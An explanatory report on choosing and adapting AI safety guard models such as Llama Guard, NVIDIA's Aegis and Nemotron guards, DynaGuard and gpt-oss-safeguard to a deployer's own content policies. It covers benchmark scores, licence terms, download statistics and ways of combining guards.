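The team also ran two smaller tests. On SimpleSafetyTests, a suite of 100 dangerous prompts, accuracy rose from 87% for the unmodified model to 98% for the Permissive guard and 100% for the Defensive one. A guard that flagged everything would also score 100%. In a test of automatically written jailbreaks, the success rate against Llama Guard fell from 66.67% to 33.33% after training. The paper describes 30 of these prompts, but it reports a rate of 88.88% for another model, which is impossible with 30. The number of prompts actually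 used is unclear and probably small.

### Learning which guard to trust

Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues also proposed running several guards together and using feedback to choose between them. Every guard starts with a weight of 1. When a message arrives, the system picks one guard at random, with a probability proportional to its weight, and uses that guard's verdict. A person or another model then supplies the correct verdict, and the system updates each weight:

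new weight = old weight × exp(−η × loss)

A wrong verdict has a larger loss, and η sets how fast the weights change. If η is 0.05, as in the main experiment, and each mistake counts as a loss of 1, a Defensive guard that makes 40 more mistakes than the Permissive one ends up with exp(−2), or about 14%, of the Permissive guard's weight. With only these two guards, the system would choose the Permissive one about 88% of the time.

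In the team's simulation, GPT-4 supplied the correct verdicts for messages from OpenAI's moderation data, and the system gradually came to favour the best guard. The system has to run every guard on every message and needs a steady supply of correct verdicts. To reduce both demands, the team suggests short periods of feedback followed by longer periods in which only the chosen guard runs.

Fernhill can choose between two guards without any of this by testing both on its labelled messages. The method is more useful if the best choice changes over time, for instance when pupils start to use new slang.

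### The Defensive guard in a video product

NVIDIA put the Defensive guard into *Cosmos-1.0-Guardrail*, the safety system for Cosmos, a family of models that generate video for training robots and other machines. The system, last updated in January 2025, has four parts. The Defensive guard and a blocklist of human-chosen keywords check text, a classifier looks for unsafe video frames, and another component blurs faces.

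The page gives two sample prompts. The system allows "A dog is playing with a ball" and blocks "A man wearing only socks". It isn't clear which part of the system blocks the socks prompt, so we can learn little from the example about the guard by itself.

NVIDIA had its own labels, its own policy and a trained guard, but it still added a keyword list for rare cases. A bank with a rule about competitors' names could similarly combine a guard with a text search.

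Under this package's licence, a user who disables or weakens a guardrail in the model automatically loses the right to use the model. Read literally, this term could apply to a deployer that raises the guard's threshold to reduce false alarms.

### NVIDIA's move to a general Llama model

NVIDIA's later guards no longer start from Llama Guard. For *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a general chat model, using an enlarged dataset of 34,248 examples. They don't directly explain the change, but they object that Meta trained Llama Guard on unreleased data, which limits other researchers' ability to build on it. Starting from a general Llama 3.1 model also let them compare their dataset with Meta's, because Meta built Llama Guard 3 8B from the same generation.

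The table gives F1 on public test sets.

| Model | OpenAI, prompts | WildGuardTest, prompts | WildGuardTest, replies | XSTest, replies | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.788 | 0.768 | 0.700 | 0.904 | 0.790 |
| NVIDIA's guard | 0.770 | 0.821 | 0.757 | 0.883 | 0.808 |
| NVIDIA's guard with topic data | 0.810 | 0.816 | 0.775 | 0.862 | 0.816 |

The paper gives Llama Guard 3's average score as 0.764, but the model's four scores average 0.790. Correcting this reduces the lead of NVIDIA's basic guard from 0.044 to 0.018. Llama Guard 3 scores higher than NVIDIA's guard on two of the four tests.

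NVIDIA's guard has a much larger lead on NVIDIA's own test set, at 0.868 against 0.773 for prompts and 0.866 against 0.657 for replies. Being tested on its developer's own data gives the guard an advantage, which is the same advantage a deployer wants from training on its own policy. The main comparison doesn't show which model is the better starting point, because it doesn't include Llama Guard 3 trained on the same new data. Fernhill could train an adapter on each model and compare the results.

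A correction to the labels had a much larger effect. Annotators had labelled whole conversations, so a refusal could be labelled "unsafe" because of the request before it. For the new dataset, three language models labelled the replies separately whenever annotators had marked the conversation unsafe. In a version of the guard without two of the other additions, removing these separate labels cut F1 on replies from 0.753 to 0.511 on WildGuardTest, and from 0.789 to 0.521 on XSTest. Fernhill should label the pupil's message and the chatbot's reply separately from the start.

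The topic data came from 1,080 conversations in which a chatbot had to follow detailed rules about what it could discuss and how. Adding this data improved the guard on four categories missing from its training policy. F1 rose from 0.699 to 0.772 on sexual image requests, from 0.895 to 0.941 on medical advice, from 0.722 to 0.748 on financial advice and from 0.875 to 0.890 on legal advice. NVIDIA generated these test prompts artificially, so real ones may be harder. But the result suggests that a company with many business rules should train on several kinds of rule, even if it needs only one at first.

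### A familiar prompt with a different answer

NVIDIA released a guard from this work as Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2. The model card includes the whole prompt, which closely follows Llama Guard's, with the same kind of opening instruction, numbered categories and conversation section. The prompt lists 23 categories by name, without descriptions.

The answer is quite different. The guard judges the user's message and the chatbot's reply in one run, and returns the results in a structured format:

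```
{"User Safety": "unsafe", "Response Safety": "safe",
 "Safety Categories": "Harassment"}
```

A deployer that switches from Llama Guard has to rewrite the code that reads the verdict. The new model's answer starts with a bracket and a field name, so the code can't take the unsafe score from the first token. It has to find each verdict in the answer and read the probability there.

"Needs Caution" is now the thirteenth category in the prompt, so an application could let a message through if the guard outputs only that category. This would give a deployer some of the choice between Defensive and Permissive behaviour without a second model, although the card reports no test of this use.

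NVIDIA released another guard in 2025 that supports nine languages. *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3 Overview* (2025) describes the same base model, the same 23 categories and nearly the same prompt. The guard's training data combines the earlier English examples, translations of them, and synthetic examples that another model labelled. NVIDIA has since added Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, a guard designed to reason about written policies.

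### Cards without a policy, data or tests

The adapter *laaj_9k_3epochs* has almost no documentation. Its card lists Llama Guard 3 8B as the base model and "laaj_9k" as the dataset, but the sections for the model's description, intended uses and data contain only the placeholder "More information needed". The training software generated the card, which still includes an automatic comment that the uploader should complete it.

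The card for *outputs*, an adapter for Llama Guard 3 1B, has even less information. It lists the training data as "an unknown dataset". The adapter was trained for ten steps with eight examples in each, so on 80 distinct examples at most. It was probably someone's attempt at a tutorial, but it appears on the hub beside serious models.

Neither header has a task tag, which normally tells users what a model is for. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found that about half of the models in one large collection from the hub had no task tag, and concluded that these were largely experiments and inactive uploads.

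The table compares the documentation of several uploads, including NVIDIA's later guards. The hub pages for NVIDIA's *Aegis-AI-Content-Safety-LlamaGuard-Defensive-1.0* and *Aegis-AI-Content-Safety-LlamaGuard-Permissive-1.0* link to the dataset and to the paper, which contains the details of these guards.

| Upload | Taxonomy | Source of labels | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis Defensive and Permissive | 13 main categories | Twelve annotators | Three datasets and two smaller tests |
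| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | 23 categories, in the card | In-house annotation, with details in a linked paper | In the linked paper |
| NVIDIA's 2025 guard | 23 categories, in the card | People and language models | Five scores, with no measure named |
| *laaj_9k_3epochs* | None | A dataset name only | None |
| *outputs* | None | "Unknown dataset" | None |
| RedHatAI's compressed Llama Guard 4 | Meta's, unchanged | No new labels | F1 and recall beside the original's |

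The missing taxonomy is the most serious gap, because a deployer can't use an adapter properly without the prompt it was trained on. Someone who downloads *laaj_9k_3epochs* doesn't know whether to give it Meta's 14 categories, a different list or no list. They could try several lists on their own test set, but a good score with one wouldn't show which other rules the adapter had learned.

Fernhill can avoid this problem by publishing any adapter with its exact prompt, its labelling instructions, the number of examples in each category, and its test results beside those of the original guard.

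### Licence terms on names and attribution

Each Llama Guard version has the licence of the Llama generation it came from, and the rules for derivatives have become stricter since the first.

| Licence | Llama Guard version | Name of a published derivative | Text to display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | First | No rule | None |
| Llama 3 | 2 | Begins with "Llama 3" | "Built with Meta Llama 3" |
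| Llama 3.1 | 3 8B | Begins with "Llama" | "Built with Llama" |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 1B and 11B-Vision | Begins with "Llama" | "Built with Llama" |
| Llama 4 | 4 | Begins with "Llama" | "Built with Llama" |

All five licences require anyone who distributes the model to include a copy of the agreement and a text file named "Notice" with Meta's copyright line. The Llama 2 licence (Meta, 2023) has no naming rule, so NVIDIA could start the names of its first two guards with "Aegis". But it bars developers from using the model or its output to improve any large language model outside the Llama 2 family (reproduced by AboutCode), so a deployer couldn't use the first Llama Guard's verdicts as training labels for a Qwen model, for example.

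Meta's Llama 3 licence introduced the rule that a derivative model's name must start with "Llama". From Llama 3.1 onwards, the licences also let developers train other models on Llama's output, provided those models follow the same rule. NVIDIA's later guards comply, but *laaj_9k_3epochs* and *outputs* don't, although their licences require it.

Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* applies the display rule to products that contain Llama and the naming rule to models trained with its help. In Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), the naming rule also covers using Llama itself to "fine tune" a model that the developer distributes. A published Llama Guard adapter seems to fall under both rules, so the safe course is to follow both.

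A deployer can have obligations without publishing any model, because the display rule also covers products and services that contain Llama. If Fernhill sells schools a chatbot with Llama Guard 4 inside, it has to supply the licence and display "Built with Llama" prominently. Meta accepts the notice in the first few sentences of an "about" page, but not in a footnote or on the last page of a long article. The Llama 3.2 licence gives developers ownership of their modifications, subject to Meta's ownership of the original.

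According to Meta's FAQ, the terms for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 restrict EU-based companies' rights to use multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Llama Guard 4 and Llama Guard 3 11B-Vision are both multimodal, so an EU company should get legal advice before building on either, or start from the text-only Llama Guard 3 8B. Companies based elsewhere can still sell products built on these models to EU customers.

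### What the hub cannot show

The hub shows only what developers choose to publish, and a company has good reasons to keep a fine-tuned guard private. Its training examples may contain customers' messages, and attackers could use a public copy to practise getting past it. Some companies never handle the adapter files. In *Llama Guard 7B*, Fireworks AI offers to train an adapter on a customer's data and deploy it, and Cloudflare lists adapter support for its hosted Llama Guard 3. A customer of either could run a custom guard without uploading anything to the hub.

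Edits to the prompt are even less visible. If a deployer deletes the Code Interpreter Abuse category and adds one for Bullying, the change exists only in its application's code, so a count of derivative models would miss it. Editing the prompt is the easiest way to adapt Llama Guard, so it may well be the most common.

Download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub counts every request for certain files, including requests that check a file's details without downloading it. It does not combine repeated downloads by the same user. A server that reloads a guard model every hour could add about 720 downloads a month, while a company that copies the model once to its own storage could add a single download and then classify millions of messages.

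Download counts can be misleading, as the two Aegis guards show. In March 2025, Hugging Face listed 135,000 downloads for the Defensive guard and 33 for the Permissive one, although both use the same data and base model and had similar numbers of likes (18 and 13). Deployers are unlikely to have preferred the Defensive guard by four thousand to one. The gap more plausibly comes from automatic downloads by people installing Cosmos, many of whom may not have known about Aegis.

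## When a model built to read policies is the better choice

Llama Guard will probably miss most of the finished essays that Fernhill's Set Work rule forbids, and training it to catch them would take about 93 person-hours. A policy-configurable guard might enforce the rule from its text alone, because its makers trained it to apply whatever written policy it receives at run time. Several are free to download. They do far better than Llama Guard on company rules, but they struggle with long policies and exceptions, and the ones that reason before answering are slower.

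### Training on thousands of policies

Meta trained the first Llama Guard on one list of six harms and varied it only by deleting and renumbering categories. Hoover and colleagues instead built DynaGuard's training data from 40,000 policies, most of them only a few rules long. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, on subjects such as returns, tone and medical anatomy, used language models to expand the set to 5,000, and combined these rules into the policies. They then had models write conversations that followed or broke each policy.

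GPT-4o labelled each conversation against one rule at a time, because general models are most accurate that way. DynaGuard had to learn the harder task of deciding whether a conversation breaks any rule in the policy. People checked 743 of the more difficult examples, and their labels agreed well with GPT-4o's (kappa 0.85).

In data like this, an offer of 10% off breaks one company's policy and is allowed under another's. The model has to read the policy to get both right, because memorising a list of harms doesn't help.

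Hoover and colleagues tested how much the varied policies mattered by training Qwen3-4B, a small general model, on different data. The table gives F1 on DynaBench, which tests company rules, and on WildGuard's test set, which covers ordinary safety harms.

| Training data for Qwen3-4B | Reasoning training | DynaBench | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 26.7 | 41.0 |
| Varied policies | No, labels only | 75.9 | 53.2 |
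| Varied policies | Yes | 75.4 | 68.0 |
| Safety data | Yes | 33.3 | 79.6 |
| An even mixture, with twice as many labelled examples | Yes | 71.8 | 74.5 |

Of the two runs that used reasoning training and the same number of examples, which make the fairest comparison, the one trained on varied policies scored 75.4 on DynaBench and the one trained on safety data scored 33.3. The gain therefore didn't come from learning the answer format or from extra practice at classifying. Reasoning training added nothing on company rules, although it helped on safety harms. The finished DynaGuard-8B also gains little from reasoning on DynaBench, scoring 73.1 when it reasons first and 72.5 when it answers at once.

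None of the test rules appeared in DynaGuard's training data, but the same team designed both sets of rules, so they were similar in style.

### What this suggests about Llama Guard

The safety data in this experiment also came with written policies, such as "Do not print harmful content", including 60 in WildGuard's data alone. A model trained on these still scored only 33.3 on company rules, so there is even less reason to expect a guard trained on one list of six harms to do well. Llama Guard 3's score of 13.1 on the same test is consistent with this.

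Newer results complicate this explanation. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) ran many guards on DynaBench and on PolicyGuardBench, the test of rule-breaking by AI agents on websites.

| Model | DynaBench F1 | PolicyGuardBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 13.2 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B (ordinary safety guard) | 70.4 | 8.0 |
| DynaGuard-4B | 75.5 | 59.3 |
| UniGuard-0.6B | 74.9 | 64.8 |
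| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (general) | 75.3 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5.2 (general) | 76.9 | 81.8 |

Qwen3Guard is an ordinary safety guard like Llama Guard, but it scored 70.4 on DynaBench, so narrow training can't be the whole reason Llama Guard failed. Part of Qwen3Guard's score might come from flagging too much, but it's hard to tell because Pham and colleagues don't report precision or recall.

UniGuard suggests that varying the format of training examples also helps. Pham and colleagues took 1,000 ordinary safety cases and presented each in several forms, such as a single message, a long conversation and a log of an AI agent's actions. Training on these raised a tiny guard model's DynaBench score from 56.7 to 74.9 without thousands of new policies. Meta trained the first Llama Guard on single exchanges, so DynaBench's longer conversations may explain some of its misses.

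DynaGuard's advantage also disappeared on PolicyGuardBench, where it scored about the same as Llama Guard 3. A guard that reads policies well in customer-service chats may not do so elsewhere.

Hoover and colleagues' results are encouraging for deployers who want to stay with Meta's models. Their full training method raised the DynaBench F1 of small Llama 3.2 models by an average of 21.3 points. Their dataset is public, so Fernhill could mix some of it into its own training data for Llama Guard. But Hoover and colleagues started from general models, so Fernhill would have to test whether adding the data also works for a guard model.

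### Guards that accept a written policy

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in 120B and 20B sizes in October 2025. The model takes a policy and a piece of content, reasons about them in writing, and gives a verdict. It follows the approach of Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts.

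OpenAI recommends this approach when harms change quickly, when a subject is too subtle for a small classifier, when a developer has few labelled examples, or when good explanations matter more than speed. Set Work meets at least two of these conditions, because Fernhill has few labels and the line between help and cheating is subtle.

A policy for Set Work could look like this:

```
# Set Work Policy
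## INSTRUCTIONS
Judge only the chatbot's last reply. Answer VIOLATION or SAFE.
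## DEFINITIONS
Set work: a task that the pupil has described as homework,
coursework or a class assignment.
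## VIOLATES
- A finished essay
- Answers to a whole worksheet
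## SAFE
- Hints, explained methods and corrections to the pupil's own work
- A worked example of a different question
```

Fernhill no longer has to present a finished essay as "unsafe", and allowed content has its own section. *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, a set of online course notes, suggests policies of 400 to 600 tokens and says that about 10,000 can still work. Fernhill should treat those figures as a starting point for its own tests. It could also borrow from the ready-made policies for this model that OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduces.

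OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model received several policies at once and had to classify each item correctly under all of them. The 120B model did so for 46.3% of items and the 20B model for 43.6%. The general models they were trained from scored 32.5% and 32.1% respectively, so the extra training helped. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%.

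Both sizes had an F1 of 82.9 on OpenAI's public moderation data. Llama Guard 3 scored 80.0 on the same data in the test by Li, Zeng and colleagues. The set-ups differed, but there is no sign of a large advantage on familiar harms.

NVIDIA's Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning is much smaller, at 4 billion parameters. NVIDIA started with Google's Gemma 3 and trained it on NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 safety data and on conversations in which a chatbot had to stay on topic. A larger model wrote explanations for the labels, and NVIDIA shortened these to one sentence each so that the guard would answer faster. A deployer can also turn the reasoning off.

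NVIDIA's example policy forbids investment advice, and the chatbot in the example recommends putting half a portfolio into Bitcoin. Such a policy is much closer to a bank's needs than a hazard list is. But NVIDIA's page gives no scores, and the evaluation it describes used NVIDIA's own safety categories, so a bank would need to test the model on its own rules.

Two guards from Chinese companies address problems that Fernhill has already met. Ant Group's *SingGuard* (2026) describes training examples in which the same content appears under different versions of a rule, so adding an exemption can change the right label from "unsafe" to "safe". Llama Guard seems to lack this training for cases like the lesson about a Nazi poster. On a test with changing rules, the trained model was right 74% of the time, compared with 65% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model of similar type. The trained model still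 got about one judgement in four wrong.

Alibaba's *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guard whose default list includes cyberbullying, academic misconduct, and encouraging minors to smoke. Fernhill had to write its own rules for all three. Before adapting any guard, a deployer should check whether another guard's default list is closer to its policy.

### Long policies and exceptions

*SafePyramid*, published in June 2026, tests how well models apply long policies. It contains 1,000 conversations in ten fields, including academic integrity, and pairs each with three policies of increasing difficulty.

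At the easiest level, a policy has about 16 rules. The middle level adds exceptions and conditions, which bring the total to about 29. For Fernhill, an exception might allow a finished essay if a teacher has asked for a model answer. The hardest level expresses a similar set of rules in invented concepts and vocabulary, so a model can't rely on what it already knows about safety.

The model has to list every rule the conversation breaks, usually five to seven, and no others. The table shows how often each model got the whole set right.

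| Model | How it read the policy | Separate rules | With exceptions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | All at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | All at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | One rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B | One rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

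These scores understate how well the models would do in most products. If a model judged each of 16 rules correctly 96% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 right only 52% of the time. Label errors compound in the same way. Language models wrote the policies and voted on the labels, and experts agreed with over 90% of the labels they reviewed. If 2% of the labels were wrong, a perfect guard would score about 72% at the easiest level. Fernhill needs one verdict on one short rule, which is a much easier task.

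The drop from 38.6% to 2.0% is still large. To apply an exception, a model has to find the rule it modifies, decide whether the exception holds, and then change its first judgement. gpt-oss-safeguard-120B could rarely do this for a whole policy. Its score rose to 42.3% when it judged one rule at a time, because the test had already gathered the relevant parts of the policy for each rule and the model no longer had to keep track of many verdicts at once.

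A deployer can do the same by putting each rule and its exceptions in a separate prompt. The drawback is that a policy with 29 rules needs 29 calls per conversation, though this hardly matters for a policy with only one or two unusual rules.

Exceptions were a common source of error even for GPT-5.5. It would apply an exception because a phrase seemed to trigger it, even though the context ruled it out. It also sometimes attributed to the chatbot a claim that it had only quoted or denied. Fernhill's test set should therefore include a reply that quotes a pupil's own essay to correct it. GPT-5.5 also refused to answer in 7.9% of cases, which the scores exclude, so a deployer that uses a general model as a guard needs a plan for refusals.

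DynaGuard's result is the most surprising, given its lead on DynaBench. Conversations in *SafePyramid* average about 13 turns, far longer than most of DynaGuard's training examples, and the rules cover safety and law rather than discounts and tone. Even on DynaBench, DynaGuard-8B was wrong on 73% of cases that needed outside facts, 61% of those with multi-clause rules and 53% of those that involved counting.

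*SafePyramid* doesn't include Llama Guard, which it classes as a guard with a fixed taxonomy. Its results show the limits of the alternatives, but not how much better they are than Llama Guard.

### Vandalism and ordinary harms

Suleymanov and colleagues tested models on a subject far from chatbot safety. They had the models apply Wikipedia's vandalism policy to 100 edits, half of which were vandalism. gpt-oss-safeguard-20B got 90% right, and the general model it came from got 86%. Their own system, CourtGuard, also got 90%. In CourtGuard, one copy of a model argues that the content breaks the policy, another argues that it doesn't, and a third decides.

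A difference of four edits in 100 is too small to show that the special training helped. Even the general model did well with a clear policy, which is more useful for a deployer to know. Llama Guard wasn't part of this test either.

Suleymanov and colleagues compared the guards on ordinary harms. Across eight datasets, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B had an average F1 of 0.78, Llama Guard 4 had 0.75 and Llama Guard 3 had 0.70. The gap between gpt-oss-safeguard-20B and Llama Guard 4 was wider on their hand-labelled set of replies to attack prompts, where the two scored 0.90 and 0.78.

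On ToxicChat, though, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B scored only 0.32, behind Llama Guard 4's 0.49. OpenAI reports 0.80 for the same model. The two tests used different samples, but the difference in policy is a likelier cause of so large a gap. OpenAI wrote a short prompt for its test, while Suleymanov and colleagues used one based on the MLCommons taxonomy, which allows some of the rude content that ToxicChat counts as toxic. Anyone who switches to a policy-reading guard still has to write a good policy.

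### Speed, cost, licences and scores

| | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 12 billion | 21 billion, with 3.6 billion active per token | 4 billion |
| GPU memory or hardware | 24 GB for the weights | 16 GB | One NVIDIA L40S |
| Output | Verdict and category codes | Reasoning, then a verdict | Separate verdicts on message and reply, with optional reasoning |
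| Score for a threshold | Probability of the first token | Of little use after reasoning | Probability of the verdict word, with reasoning off |
| Images | Yes | No | No |
| Licence | Llama 4, with naming and display rules | Apache 2.0 | NVIDIA's open model licence and Google's Gemma terms |

Most of the extra delay comes from writing the reasoning. If a server produces 100 tokens a second, a five-token answer from Llama Guard takes 0.05 seconds to write, while 200 tokens of reasoning take two seconds. A pupil would notice that wait before every reply. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* describes low, medium and high reasoning settings, so Fernhill can test whether the lowest is good enough.

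Safety reasoning can require substantial computing power, even at a large company. In some recent launches, OpenAI devoted as much as 16% of its total computing power to it.

Memory is less of an obstacle than one might expect from the parameter counts. TechInformed reports that the 20B model fits on a GPU with 16 GB of memory, less than Llama Guard 4 needs at normal precision. The 120B version needs a single H100, a much more expensive GPU.

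OpenAI doesn't offer either size of gpt-oss-safeguard through its own API, so deployers have to run the model on their own servers or use another company's. The example in Groq's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* sends a complete written policy with the request, whereas Groq's example for Llama Guard 4 has no place for one. That may be enough reason for a deployer without GPUs to choose gpt-oss-safeguard.

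The Apache licence has no equivalent of Meta's rules on names and "Built with Llama" notices, although OpenAI adds a usage policy. The model handles only text, so a deployer that checks images will still need Llama Guard 4 or another image guard.

Llama Guard's clearest advantage is its score, which lets a deployer make the guard stricter by moving a threshold. gpt-oss-safeguard reasons before it gives its verdict, so the probability of the final word will usually be close to 0 or 1. *gpt-oss-safeguard*, Mozilla.ai's guide to its wrapper for the model, describes a reply that ends in "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". To make such a guard stricter, a deployer has to rewrite the policy. *YuFeng-XGuard* offers a compromise, with a verdict and score from the first token and an optional explanation.

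A deployer can take a guard's confidence scores at face value only if they match its accuracy on the deployer's own rules. Pham and colleagues measured the average gap between each guard's confidence and its accuracy. On DynaBench the gap was 41 points for Llama Guard 3, 19 for DynaGuard-4B and 6 for UniGuard. Llama Guard's scores might still rank messages in a useful order, but Fernhill shouldn't read a score of 0.95 as near certainty on a business rule.

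Explanations can help people find unclear wording in a policy, and a chat model can use them to correct its reply. When Ministral-8B received DynaGuard's explanations, it followed the task's instructions 63.8% of the time, up from 57.3%. DynaGuard spotted 157 of the 232 failures, but Ministral-8B fixed only 32. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include invented content, such as rules that aren't in the policy, so a teacher who reviews a blocked reply should check the explanation against the actual rule.

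### Combining two guards

A deployer can use more than one guard. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, then runs Safety Reasoner on only that content.

Suppose Llama Guard checks 10,000 messages, catches 80 of 100 violations and raises 495 false alarms, as in the earlier example. A second, slower guard then reviews the 575 flagged messages. If it confirms 90% of the real violations and 10% of the false alarms, 72 violations and about 50 false alarms remain. Precision rises from 14% to 59%, and the second guard handles less than 6% of the traffic. The gain would be smaller if both guards tend to make the same mistakes.

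This arrangement can only remove false alarms. If Llama Guard misses a violation, it never reaches the second guard, which is why OpenAI sets its fast classifiers to catch as much as possible. The arrangement suits Fernhill's history lessons, which Llama Guard may wrongly flag as hate. It would fail for Set Work, because Llama Guard would label most finished essays "safe" and never pass them on.

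For Set Work, the second guard has to check every reply from the chatbot. Fernhill can run both guards at the same time, so the pupil waits only for the slower one. It could also show the reply before the second guard finishes and withdraw it if that guard flags it, as OpenAI does in some products. Withdrawing a reply after the pupil has seen it is acceptable for an essay but not for encouragement to self-harm, so Llama Guard should check for that before the pupil sees anything.

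The better choice can change as Fernhill collects labels. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Fernhill could begin with the policy-reading guard, have teachers correct a sample of its verdicts, and later use those labels to train a Llama Guard adapter, which would be faster and would provide a score. But if the homework rule changes every term, Fernhill should stay with the policy-reading guard, because updating it takes only a new paragraph in the policy.

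| Policy difference | Method to try first | If it fails the deployer's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a category | Delete it from Llama Guard's list | Have a policy-configurable guard review what Llama Guard flags |
| Narrow a category | Rewrite its description and add allowed examples | Have a policy-configurable guard review the flags in that category |
| Widen a category | Rewrite its description and lower the threshold | Fine-tune, or have a second guard check all messages for the added content |
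| Add a familiar harm, such as bullying | Add a category with examples | Fine-tune, or use a guard whose default list includes it |
| Add a business rule that needs judgement | Llama Guard for standard harms, and a policy-configurable guard for the rule | Fine-tune a separate adapter for the rule |
| Add a rule about exact words, counts or links | Ordinary code, such as a text search | Add a policy-configurable guard for the cases that code misses |
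| Add a rule that depends on outside facts | Look up the facts and give them to a policy-configurable guard | Send uncertain cases to a person |
| Adopt a long policy with many exceptions | A policy-configurable guard, with one rule and its exceptions per call | Simplify the policy, or use a stronger general model |
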